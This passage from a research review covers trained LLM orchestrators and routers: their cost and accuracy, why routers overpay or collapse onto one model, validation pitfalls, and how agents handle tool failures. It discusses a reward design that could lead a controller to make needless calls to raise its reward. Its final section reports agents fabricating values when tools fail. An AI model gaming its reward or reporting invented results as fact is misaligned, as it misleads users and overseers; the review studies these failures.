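Most of the small model's improvement came from access to stronger models. When Qwen3-8B could call them, prompting alone raised its HLE score from 4.7 to 30.6, and training added another 6.5 points. Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two-thirds. The trained controller made about 8 calls per task, including 1.6 to GPT-5, whereas the untrained one made 12, including 6 to GPT-5. The trained controller also cost less than a third as much as GPT-5 with basic tools. These results date from late 2025, and newer models have since outperformed every model in the pool.

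Most surprisingly, giving GPT-5 other models to call lowered its HLE score from 35.1 to 21.2, below its score with no tools. It called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per task and itself 2.7 times. In a pilot study on 300 HLE questions, the team told the prompted controllers to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, while Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73%.

Su and colleagues see GPT-5's choices as a bias towards its own family of models. GPT-5 may instead have been following the instruction to save money, since GPT-5-mini was also cheap and fairly capable. A test with an equally good cheap model from another company would help separate the two explanations. The setup also matters. In *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT models prompted to choose between answering a question and passing it on mostly answered it themselves. The Qwen models behaved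 more consistently across the two studies, and in *xRouter* they sent over 75% of their calls to GPT-5.

### Swapping the pool

Su and colleagues then replaced the models in the pool with ones the controller had never called in training. The new pool included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and several open models, but not GPT-5. The trained controller still beat every prompted one, though its scores fell sharply on two of the three benchmarks.

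| Controller | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 37.1 → 22.0 | 76.3 → 73.8 | 80.2 → 48.8 | 9.2¢ → 34.8¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 30.6 → 12.6 | 68.9 → 34.9 | 72.3 → 38.3 | 27.6¢ → 37.9¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | 34.6 → 17.8 | 72.8 → 53.6 | 76.8 → 43.4 | 52.5¢ → 102.4¢ |
| GPT-5, prompted | 21.2 → 16.4 | 57.5 → 54.8 | 62.3 → 44.8 | 17.8¢ → 81.3¢ |

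The controller's scores may have fallen because the new pool was weaker or because the controller had learned behavior that suited the old pool. The evidence mostly supports the first explanation. The prompted versions of Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.1 had no training on the old pool, yet they lost slightly more than the trained controller on both HLE and τ²-Bench. The new pool's strongest model, Claude Opus 4.1, was also much weaker than the old pool's. Working alone with basic tools, it scored 19.8 on HLE and 46.0 on τ²-Bench, just below the trained controller's 22.0 and 48.8. Measuring the effect of training on the old pool would require training a second controller on the new pool and comparing the two.

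A weak pool is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-5 scored 77.7 on τ²-Bench with basic tools and 44.8 when it could also call the new models. It still had the basic tools, so it seems to have lost points by delegating work it could have done better itself. The 8-billion-parameter controller did not have the option of doing the work well itself, since untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 40.7 with basic tools.

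Changing the prices had almost no effect on accuracy. With the original models and another provider's price list, the trained controller scored 36.9 on HLE and 80.4 on τ²-Bench. An operator can probably change prices without retraining, but accuracy is likely to drop a lot if the pool loses its strongest model.

### Learning when to call

In *Router-R1*, Zhang, Feng and You (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter controllers to answer factual questions with up to four calls to a pool of six larger models. After each reply, the controller either asks another question or gives its final answer. The Qwen version averaged 41.6% on seven benchmarks. A fixed rule of calling the largest model once and having the same small model write the answer averaged 33.8%.

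That version paid no attention to cost. For answers in the correct format, the full reward is

R = (1 − α) × correctness + α × cheapness

where both measures run from 0 to 1. Averaging the published results over the four datasets on which Zhang and colleagues varied α gives the following figures, with cost in arbitrary units.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Router-R1, α = 0 | 39.0% | 134.6 |
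| Router-R1, α = 0.6 | 38.9% | 116.0 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.7 | 27.2% | 27.0 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.8 | 25.8% | 25.9 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.9 | 22.9% | 5.7 |
| Always the largest model | 30.1% | 19.5 |

Between α = 0.6 and α = 0.7, the controller switches abruptly from a careful, expensive policy to a cheaper one that is worse than always calling the largest model and still costs more. This may be because the formula rewards low cost even when the answer is wrong. At α = 0.7, a wrong answer that costs almost nothing earns close to 0.7, while a correct answer at the highest cost earns 0.3. Exactly where the switch happens also depends on how the program rescales costs, so the formula alone does not determine it.

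xRouter avoids this problem with a reward of

R = success × (K − λC)

where success is 0 or 1, K is a fixed bonus and C is the total cost of the calls. As in ToolOrchestra, a wrong answer earns nothing, however cheap it was. The controller, based on Qwen2.5-7B, can answer a question itself, call a model and write its own answer from the reply, or pass on a model's reply unchanged.

Training raised xRouter's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 57% to 83% and cut its cost by a third. GPT-5 in the same role scored 84% at about nine times the cost. But a single cheap model was sometimes the better choice. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5-mini alone scored 76.8%, while the best version of xRouter scored 71.7% at almost the same cost. GPT-5-mini was one of the models xRouter could call, so xRouter would have done better by calling it every time.

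xRouter did much better than any single model on a coding benchmark, with 67.7% against 44.8% for the best of them. However, GPT-5 scored only 17.6% in that test. It scores above 80% on a later edition of the same benchmark in other teams' tests, so something other than coding ability, such as the format of its answers, probably held it back.

### Learning what to say, and to whom

ToolOrchestra's controller writes its own instructions to the models it calls, but the reward does not show how much good instructions contribute. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter controller that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step includes an instruction, the model that should carry it out, and the earlier results that model may see. For a programming problem,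 the Conductor might have one model devise an algorithm and a second model read that answer and implement it. Hiding earlier results can also be useful, because it lets models make independent attempts.

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on only 960 problems, with a reward of 0 for a plan that the software could not read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for a correct answer. They also trained a smaller version with 3 billion parameters. It chose each model about as often as the larger version did but scored lower on programming problems, which the team attributes to the larger version writing better instructions. If that is right, improving only the choice of model would miss part of the possible gain.

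The Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its lead was much larger when the other models could reason less. With their answers capped at 4,096 tokens and their reasoning kept to a minimum, the Conductor scored 66.7% and the best single model scored 46.7%. Without these limits, the scores were 93.3% and 90.8%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that splitting a task into steps partly replaces longer reasoning by a single model.

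The basic Conductor writes its whole plan before it receives any results, so it cannot react if a step fails. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained a version that can call itself, read the outcome of its first plan and write another. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 performed unexpectedly poorly, this version shifted work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in its second plan, and its score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. It gained one point on GPQA Diamond but did not improve on AIME.

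### Evolving a selector

In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller controller. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the conversation so far, and a layer with about 10,000 parameters converts the model's internal activity into scores for seven LLMs and three roles. The thinker plans, the worker carries out part of the task, and the verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The controller picks one LLM and one role each turn, and stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after a fixed number of turns, usually five. Each role has a fixed prompt, so the controller writes no instructions.

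Xu and colleagues trained this layer, and a few thousand other parameters in the small model, with an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, the algorithm makes about 32 randomly altered copies of the parameters and tests each copy 16 times. It then averages the copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and starts the next round from the result. They chose this method because each parameter has only a tiny effect on a reward that is either 0 or 1, so the usual estimates of how to change each parameter are very noisy. On programming problems, the evolved controller scored 61.5%, while REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 25.3% with a comparable training budget. Training on labelled examples of good choices scored 59.2%, but such labels become impractical to produce when a task takes several turns.

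Choosing roles and choosing models both improved the controller's average score on four benchmarks. It scored 70.4% with both, 67.0% without the roles, and 66.0% when it could assign roles but had to use GPT-5 for all of them. Some of the benefit from choosing models may come from recognising the type of task. A simple classifier could identify without error which of the four benchmarks a question came from, using the small model's internal activity. A controller with that information could do much of what Lee's lookup table does.

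Sakana AI, which developed the Conductor and TRINITY, turned this research into a commercial product called Fugu in 2026. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, it is a language model that answers a request itself or assembles a team of models, which can include copies of itself. Customers send requests to a single address and do not have to manage the models behind it, but they can exclude particular models for privacy or legal reasons. A larger version, Fugu Ultra, performed about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning benchmarks, although its pool included neither model.

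The company also presents Fugu as protection against losing access to a provider, because the controller can switch to other models. ToolOrchestra's results suggest this works well if the remaining models are about as good as the lost one. If they are much weaker, the service will probably keep running but give worse answers.

### How training goes wrong

Some controllers never learn to delegate. Qian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B kept trying to solve problems through its own long reasoning, even when they trained it to call other models. The older Qwen2.5-7B learned to delegate, but the smaller Qwen2.5-3B did not. This is hard to correct by training on comparisons between attempts, because such training can only reinforce what the controller has tried. If a controller calls another model in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain such a call, and the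 other groups provide no evidence that calling would have helped.

Qian and colleagues suggest showing the controller examples of good delegation before reinforcement learning begins. But Nielsen and colleagues, who put sample plans in the Conductor's prompt, found that plans from the same kinds of task as the training problems led to worse results than plans from other kinds (58.3% versus 64.3% on programming problems). They think the controller copied the familiar plans and explored less.

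The opposite failure is sending everything to one model. When Xu and colleagues replaced evolution with random search, the controller often settled on a single model or a single role. After training with REINFORCE, the controller still chose among the models almost evenly. Using only a few models can still work well. On programming problems, TRINITY's evolved controller used only the three strongest models in its pool and outperformed each of them.

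A controller that uses many models may still follow a simple routine. xRouter's controller usually read the question, picked a model and formatted the reply. It did not learn to switch models after a poor result or to have several models refine an answer. Qian and colleagues attribute this to weak exploration in current reinforcement learning. Their settings probably contributed too, because they allowed at most three turns and disabled simultaneous and chained calls to save money.

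A controller may also learn to make unnecessary calls to increase its reward. ToolOrchestra's reward formula creates this incentive because it counts how often an attempt calls each preferred tool. In the example of the employee with confidential files, the weights are 1 for local search and two open models, and 0 for everything else, including cost and time. An attempt that solves the task with ten local searches would therefore get a higher reward than one that solves it with two, even if the extra searches achieve nothing. Su and colleagues do not report that this happened, but their measure of how well a controller follows preferences also rises with the number of calls, so it cannot distinguish following preferences from making unnecessary calls. Rewarding the share of calls that go to preferred tools would remove the incentive.

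All these systems also score each attempt as a whole, so training can reinforce bad steps along with good ones. In an example from Router-R1, the controller had to identify which of two films had the director who died first. Another model returned 2017 as the year of one director's death and 2018 as the other's. The controller's reasoning correctly placed the second death later, but then treated that director as the first to die and gave that director's film as the answer. This matched the reference answer, so the reward for correctness would be 1. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 works and found only one that explicitly estimates how the outcome would have changed without a particular message. The problem grows with the length of the task. Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300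 agents over 4,000 steps, and a single score at the end of a task that long carries very little information about any one step.

Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a controller to decide when to stop. Controllers do learn something about stopping from the reward for the whole task, but what they learn depends on how that reward scores failure. In ToolOrchestra and xRouter, a failed attempt gets zero reward whether it cost two cents or two dollars, so the controller gains nothing by giving up early on a hopeless task. When α is above zero, Router-R1 gives cheap failures a higher reward than expensive ones, but this also encourages the controller to give up on questions that another call might have answered.

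## When and why do trained controllers choose wrongly?

A controller has chosen wrongly if another component would have given a better result for its price. Routing loss measures how much the mistake cost. It is the utility of the oracle's choice minus the utility of the choice the controller made. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, calculate it for each request as

max_i (s_i − λc_i) − (s_a − λc_a)

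where s_i is the score that model i received, c_i is the cost of its call, and a is the model the router chose. The formula uses actual results instead of probabilities, so it also counts bad luck as a loss.

Suppose again that a small model costs 1 unit, a strong model costs 10, and λ = 0.01. The utilities are in brackets.

| What the models would do | Oracle's choice | Router's choice | Routing loss |
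|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong model succeeds | Strong (0.90) | Small (−0.01) | 0.91 |
| Both succeed | Small (0.99) | Strong (0.90) | 0.09 |
| Both fail | Small (−0.01) | Strong (−0.10) | 0.09 |

Sending a hard request to the small model loses a correct answer, while sending an easy one to the strong model only wastes money. At these prices, one lost answer is as bad as ten unnecessary calls to the strong model. A router can therefore choose wrongly very often and still lose little if most of its errors are unnecessary calls, as with Switchcraft, which used a more expensive model than needed on 52% of requests. The share of wrong choices is a poor measure of a router unless the two kinds of error are counted separately.

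Most of the evidence concerns routers, because researchers cannot test every alternative to each of an orchestrator's choices.

### Why routers overpay

Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tested routers that pick the highest-scoring model whose cost is below a cap. On RouterBench, a benchmark with stored answers from 11 models, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4 once the cap was high enough. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the equally good models used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

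On 94.7% of RouterBench requests, at least two models with different prices did equally well, so routers had many chances to overpay. Small prediction errors decide which of these models gets the higher score, but they don't fully explain the overpaying. If the errors were equally likely to favour either model, the router would pick the cheaper one half the time.

Lai and colleagues confirmed this by adding random noise to the scores, which favoured the more expensive model in about 50% of ties. The figure rose to 79.3% when they also gave each model a small bonus based on its average performance in training, and returned to about 50% when they shuffled the bonuses among the models.

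Trained routers have a similar built-in bonus. Each router's score for a model can be split into the model's average over all requests and a remainder specific to the request. One regression router preferred the more expensive model in 97.6% of ties, and in 98.6% when it used only the averages. None of the three types of router showed this preference when it used only the remainders. The averages help when GPT-4 is better for a request, but they also determine the choice when it is not. In nearest-neighbour routers, the preference grew with the number of neighbours, because an estimate based on more requests is closer to the model's overall average.

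A cost penalty gives some protection against choosing an expensive model unnecessarily. At λ = 0.01, a router has to overstate the strong model's advantage by more than 0.09 before it chooses that model over a cheaper one that would do equally well. If cost is capped but not penalized, any overstatement is enough. But a penalty can also steer the router away from the strong model when its advantage is real but small. A router that Lai and colleagues trained with a cost penalty did not match the strongest single model on any of their four benchmarks.

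The paper's own method, EquiRouter, uses cost only to break ties. For each training request, it compares pairs of models and learns to rank the one with the better result higher, or the cheaper one if the results are equal or nearly equal. On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched the strongest model's performance at 89% of that model's cost, compared with 98% for the best rival. On RouterEval, which has a larger pool of models, the figures were 78% and 87%.

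However, the rule for ties contributed little to these savings. Without it, EquiRouter's costs rose only to 89.3% and 78.8%. These figures measure the cost of reaching one level of quality, and the rule may matter more when the cap is high.

### When one label dominates

Other routers make the opposite mistake and send everything to the cheapest model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, used four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. They took 12,000 requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and labelled each with the smallest model whose answer an LLM judge marked as fully correct. They then trained three routers on these requests to predict the label.

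The smallest model was labelled the correct choice for 79.3% of the 3,000 test requests, and all three routers learned to choose it almost every time, much as some orchestrators settle on a single model during training. One router sent 621 requests to a model that was too small and one to a model that was larger than necessary. A router trained on random numbers instead of request features did equally well, as did one trained on shuffled labels.

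The problem was the training target. Always predicting the most common label is right 79.3% of the time, so this solution scored well in training. But suppose the small model can handle 60% of a certain type of request and the strong model can handle all of them. The most likely label is "small", but at λ = 0.01 the small model's expected utility is 0.59 and the strong model's is 0.90. A router that always picked the most likely label would lose an average of 0.31 in utility on each of these requests. Predicting each model's chance of success separately, as *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* does, avoids this problem.

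Garg and Sagtani instead gave the rare labels more weight in training. The router then identified 54.8% of the requests that needed the largest model, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. It identified 13.3% and 9.3% of the requests that needed the two middle sizes, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels. Weights based on rarity also don't account for how serious each mistake is.

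The collapse matters more on harder questions. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, Garg and Sagtani report 54.1% for the router against a ceiling of about 82.1%. The two figures probably measure different things. The ceiling is the share of questions the largest model answered correctly, while 54.1% is close to the share of solvable questions for which the smallest model was the right label. Comparing the models' accuracy directly gives a similar gap. The smallest model answered 53.2% of the questions correctly, so always choosing it is about 29 points less accurate than always choosing the largest. Part of the problem is that the router learned from everyday instructions and was then tested on exam questions.

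For one medical question about a supplement for a five-day-old breastfed boy, the router chose the smallest model. That model answered "rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

Overpaying and collapsing onto the cheapest model have the same cause. When a router cannot predict from a request which model will succeed, its choice reflects what is usually true across requests. A router that predicts quality then favours the model with the best average quality, and a router that predicts the cheapest adequate model favours the small model.

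Luck makes the labels even less informative. A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a label that names the cheapest correct model will sometimes name one that guessed. *Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by grouping similar requests. It divides each request's label among the models that answered correctly, giving more weight to those that solved more of the group. It does not correct for unlucky failures, because a model that answered wrongly gets no weight even if it solved 90% of the group. The paper's router did 7.8% better on average than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the models in its pool, but that comparison does not show how much the new labels helped.

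### Requests unlike the training data

A router can do well in testing but fail when users bring it a new kind of task. Zhou and colleagues built CodeRouterBench, a set of about 10,000 programming tasks with results from eight models. They trained routers on nine kinds of short tasks, such as completing a function or writing tests. They then tested the routers on new short tasks and on tasks that require a model to navigate a whole code repository and fix or extend it over many steps.

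| Method | Short tasks | Repository tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 47.3% | 19.6% |
| BERT classifier | 47.2% | 21.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 46.2% | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| ACRouter | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Oracle | 57.0% | 75.9% |

Every trained router beat the best single model on short tasks, but the simpler routers scored below random choice on repository tasks. These had learned to rely on cheaper models, which are often good enough for short tasks and sometimes better than expensive ones. Qwen3-Max, for instance, scored 82.7% at writing tests, against 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but solved only 8.9% of the repository tasks. The matrix factorisation router got exactly the same score on these tasks at almost the same cost, so it probably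 sent them all to Qwen3-Max. Random choice did better because it sent some tasks to strong models.

The sample is small. Zhou and colleagues describe 176 repository tasks, but the routers' percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 112. By that count, the BERT classifier solved 24 tasks and random choice solved 35, a difference that could be due to chance. Matrix factorisation solved only 10, and its gap from random choice is less likely to be due to chance.

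The fine-tuned language model held up much better than the simpler routers, perhaps because it could detect that the tasks were difficult, or perhaps just because it tended to choose expensive models. It spent $75 on the repository tasks, compared with $89 for always calling Opus, which solved slightly more of them.

ACRouter, the team's own system, keeps learning while in use. For each task, it looks up the ten most similar tasks in its memory and combines their results with the fine-tuned model's recommendation. It then checks the chosen model's output, by running the code where possible, and stores the score. Two bandit routers that also learned during the test solved 46% and 50% of the repository tasks, far more than the simple routers with fixed training. ACRouter solved eight more tasks than the fine-tuned model alone, a gain of about seven percentage points.

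Broader training data also helps. Wu and colleagues trained their router on general instructions, mathematics and exam questions together, so that it could not rely on the quirks of one subject. Its score for predicting the small model's failures, where guessing would give 50%, fell only from 68.7% on familiar kinds of task to 65.5% on unfamiliar ones. The score of a router based on embeddings of the request fell from 59.5% to 55.2%. Both routers faced a milder change of task than the move from short programming tasks to whole repositories.

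### A pool that has changed

A router can also become outdated even if the requests don't change, because providers release new models, update old ones and change prices. Suppose the strong model has a 0.85 chance of solving a certain type of request, for an expected utility of 0.75 at λ = 0.01. A provider then releases a model that costs 2 units and succeeds 90% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.88. The router still sends these requests to the strong model, which loses 0.13 in expected utility per request.

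Model rankings can change quickly. In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison on repository tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best single model, solving 57.1%. In a later run, GPT-5.4 solved 75.0%. It also solved more tasks than ACRouter and cost less, $41 against $53. Whether the model or the test setup had changed, a router using the earlier records would still have favoured Opus.

Missing answers can also make records misleading. GLM-5 scored 47.2% on algorithm design in the training data, the highest of any model, so a lookup table sent it those tasks. In the test data it scored 26.5%, while Qwen3.5-Plus scored 40.9%. Zhou and colleagues attribute GLM-5's low score partly to missing answers, which they counted as failures.

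How well a controller chooses depends heavily on what it knows about past performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to act as a router with short written descriptions of the models, scored 41.4% on the short tasks, not far above random choice. Telling it the type of task made no difference. Giving it a table of each model's past scores by task type raised the result to 47.7%, about the same as a lookup table based on those scores. The prompted model could use the scores but did not have them to begin with, and such scores go out of date.

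Retraining is the obvious remedy, and it is easier with a nearest-neighbour router. ACRouter updates itself and discards its oldest records once it has 20,000. Its test had only about 3,000 short tasks, too few to show whether discarding old records helps. An adaptive router also can't learn about a new model until it tries it, so an operator may do better to run a fixed sample of requests on every model at regular intervals.

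### Requests that only look alike

A router can choose the wrong specialist when a request uses the vocabulary of one subject but is about another. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) gives the example "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" Words like "net" and "load" are common in computing, so a router may choose a computing specialist even if the conversation is about fishing nets. The specialist then gives a confident, well-written answer about network traffic.

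Mars calls this transitive expert error, by analogy with human experts who apply the methods of their own field to a problem that only looks similar. The router chooses wrongly because it compares requests by their wording. The specialist does not correct the mistake because it was not trained to recognise questions outside its subject. The result is much the same when the pool contains no suitable specialist and the router has to choose from it anyway.

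One proposed remedy is to call several specialists when their scores are close and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This costs more, and it fails if they all misread the question in the same way. Another is to let the router decline, as Switchcraft does when it predicts that every model will fail.

Mars's argument is theoretical, with no new experiments, and much of it concerns mixture-of-experts networks. Nobody seems to have measured how often this error occurs. In systems with separate components, the danger is probably greatest for narrow tools, such as a search service that covers only network manuals. A general-purpose LLM that receives the whole conversation could still recognize that the question is about fishing. Surface wording clearly does affect routing, though. Hand-written rules failed on OrchestraBench's misleading tasks, and OrcaRouter changed many of its choices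 when the team reworded requests.

People can also deliberately construct inputs that mislead a router.

### How much could a better router gain?

The oracle's lead over the best single model is an upper limit on what routing can add, but part of that lead comes from luck, which no router can predict.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* tested eight small open models on four benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, but the best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that lead. On a set of 200 school mathematics problems, the router solved three more than the best single model. In a separate comparison of eleven policies, even the best policy's gain over the best single model was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

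The routers may have missed useful clues in the requests, or the requests may have contained few. Luck could account for much of the gap on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the best model answered 60.7% correctly. If the other seven had guessed independently among four options, at least one would have been right on 87% of the questions that the best model missed. This would give the oracle a lead of 34 points, close to the measured 30.7. The study's statistical tests show that the gap would appear again on new questions, but lucky guesses would also produce a gap each time. Guessing cannot explain everything, since the gap was 20 points on the mathematics problems, where a guess is rarely right.

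Grading errors can inflate the gap in the same way. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers at random. If ten models all get a question wrong, the judge has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of their answers. When that happens, the oracle's score includes a question that no model solved.

Cut-off answers can create a gap between the oracle's score and each model's score, even when both models can solve the same questions. Suppose two models can solve the same 90% of questions, but a length limit cuts off a fifth of each model's answers before they reach a conclusion. Each model then scores 72%. If the cut-offs are independent, at least one answer is complete 96% of the time, so an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever there is one scores 86.4%. A router could gain those 14 points only by predicting which answer would run too long, whereas raising the limit would remove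 the problem.

Garg and Sagtani measured how much marking matters by comparing their LLM judge with the official answer keys for MMLU and for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Questions and marking | Smallest model | Largest model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLM judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU, answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, LLM judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
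| MedQA, answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

The judge overstated the benefit of the largest model on MedQA and understated it by almost half on MMLU. Garg and Sagtani think it scored fluent medical explanations with wrong answers too high and correct answers with poor explanations too low. Their length limits also cut off 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers. The answer-key figures leave out answers in which a program could not find an answer letter. On MMLU, this removed 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's, so the true difference between them is probably a little larger.

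Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of the gains from routing are substantially inflated. But their MMLU results point the other way, which suggests that faulty marking can make these estimates either too high or too low. The same errors distort the labels that routers learn from. Garg and Sagtani recommend using answer keys wherever they exist and setting length limits that cut off fewer than 5% of answers.

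### Why a router that passes validation can still fail

An operator usually has several candidate routers or settings and wants the cheapest one that is good enough. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice. The routers in the study could decline requests, so each had to answer a minimum share of them and stay within a maximum error rate on those it answered. The team used stored RouterBench results for 19 types of task. They built the candidates on 20% of the data, checked them on another 20%, and tested the chosen router on the remaining 60%.

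In 91.82% of cases, at least one candidate passed the check. The cheapest candidate that passed then broke a limit in the final test 32.22% of the time. More of these failures came from answering too few requests than from making too many errors.

A router that exceeds an error limit can still pass a check by chance. Suppose the limit is 30% errors and a router's true error rate is 31%. It would pass a check on 200 requests about 40% of the time. With ten such routers and independent results, at least one would pass 99% of the time. Real candidates are checked on the same requests, so their results are not independent, but checking more of them still makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Choosing the cheapest router that passes increases the risk, because routers save money by using weaker models or declining more requests, and both bring them closer to the limits.

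Chance also affects the final test. A router exactly at a limit would appear to break it about half the time, so some of the failures are not real. But many were too large to dismiss as chance, with the average failure missing a limit by 3.15 percentage points.

The team compared several stricter rules.

| Rule | Cases with an approved router | Approved routers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.8% | 32.2% |
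| Choose on one sample, check on another | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Pass by at least 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Pass by at least 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.7% |

Checking routers on a second sample helped less than adding a safety margin, since a router can still pass the second check by luck. MARC-P, the team's own method, draws 1,000 random resamples of the checking data to estimate how much each router's results might vary. It keeps only the routers whose pessimistic estimates meet both limits with 5 points to spare. It then picks the one with the widest margin among those within 25% of the lowest cost, or approves nothing if no router qualifies.

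MARC-P's reliability increased costs. When the aim was to minimise average cost, the routers it approved cost about 2.4 times as much per request as the cheapest ones that passed, although the two averages cover slightly different cases. A plain 10-point margin was almost as reliable as MARC-P and is much simpler to apply.

The problem was just as common among learned routers. Hu and colleagues tested 48 versions of a nearest-neighbour router on ten other datasets. The cheapest version that passed the check then failed the final test in 334 of 983 cases. MARC-P reduced this to 31 of 828. The checking data and final test data came from the same set of requests, so these results do not measure the effects of new kinds of task or a changed pool.

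With more checking data, MARC-P approved more routers and fewer of them failed. When the checking sample grew from 10% to 40% of the RouterBench data, the share of cases in which MARC-P approved a router rose from 83.6% to 86.6%. The share of all cases in which it approved a router that then failed fell from 1.34% to 0.42%.

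## Do agents notice when a tool has failed?

An agent is an LLM that works through a task by calling tools, so it acts as its own orchestrator. Suppose an agent has to add up a shop's sales, and the database tool returns only half of the rows. The agent has to notice that rows are missing, change its plan (for example, by reading the sales from a file instead) and find the correct total. If it cannot find the correct total, it has to say so.

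A benchmark that checks only the total doesn't measure these four steps separately. It gives the same score to an agent that confidently reports half the sales as the total and to one that explains that the data is incomplete. Failures at different steps also need different fixes. An agent that missed the gap needs a check on tool results, while one that noticed it but had nowhere else to look needs a second source.

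### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan measured separately whether agents noticed a failure, replanned and recovered, using 1,920 trials. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In four-fifths of the trials, the test software interfered with one tool call, usually early in the task. The call timed out, the tool disappeared, the tool rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or the call returned a plausible but wrong value. Only the wrong value came without an error message.

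An LLM judge assessed whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. The judge was given the result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there was a fault. Kraishan also coded 92 trials by hand and agreed with the judge on 86% of them. The results leave out 226 trials in which the agent never made the call that was due to fail.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
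|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as a problem, but only 58.8% of the wrong values. The 58.8% overstates how often they noticed a wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had worked. If they would have raised alarms at that rate whatever the tool returned, the wrong value triggered an alarm in only about 44% of the remaining trials, compared with about 88% for an explicit error.

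The kind of explicit error made almost no difference, even though a timeout only requires a retry and a missing tool requires a new plan. Agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of the result. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, for example by checking a fuel reading against the size of the tank.

### What counts as recovery

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as when the same model did the task without a fault. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7% for three other models.

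A fault's effect therefore has to be measured against the 63.3% baseline. Measuring from 100% would make a timeout appear to ruin 40% of trials. The timeout result is less than four points below the baseline, which could be chance, and only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

This measure records only changes to the environment, so it can miss harm from wrong values, which look almost harmless on it. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user, the account does not change, and the trial can still count as recovered.

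Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6% of trials) as when they did not (55.7%). This comparison mixes different kinds of fault, including wrong values, which are hard to notice but fairly easy to recover from. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but the link was no longer statistically reliable once Kraishan also allowed for differences between the models.

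### Partial data and fabrication

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded what agents told the user, which Kraishan's study did not. It covered 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each with more than one way to reach the answer. An LLM judge compared every final answer with the correct one. Answers that stated wrong or unsupported values as fact counted as fabricated, and those that reported the data was unavailable or gave no result counted as honest failures.

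| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

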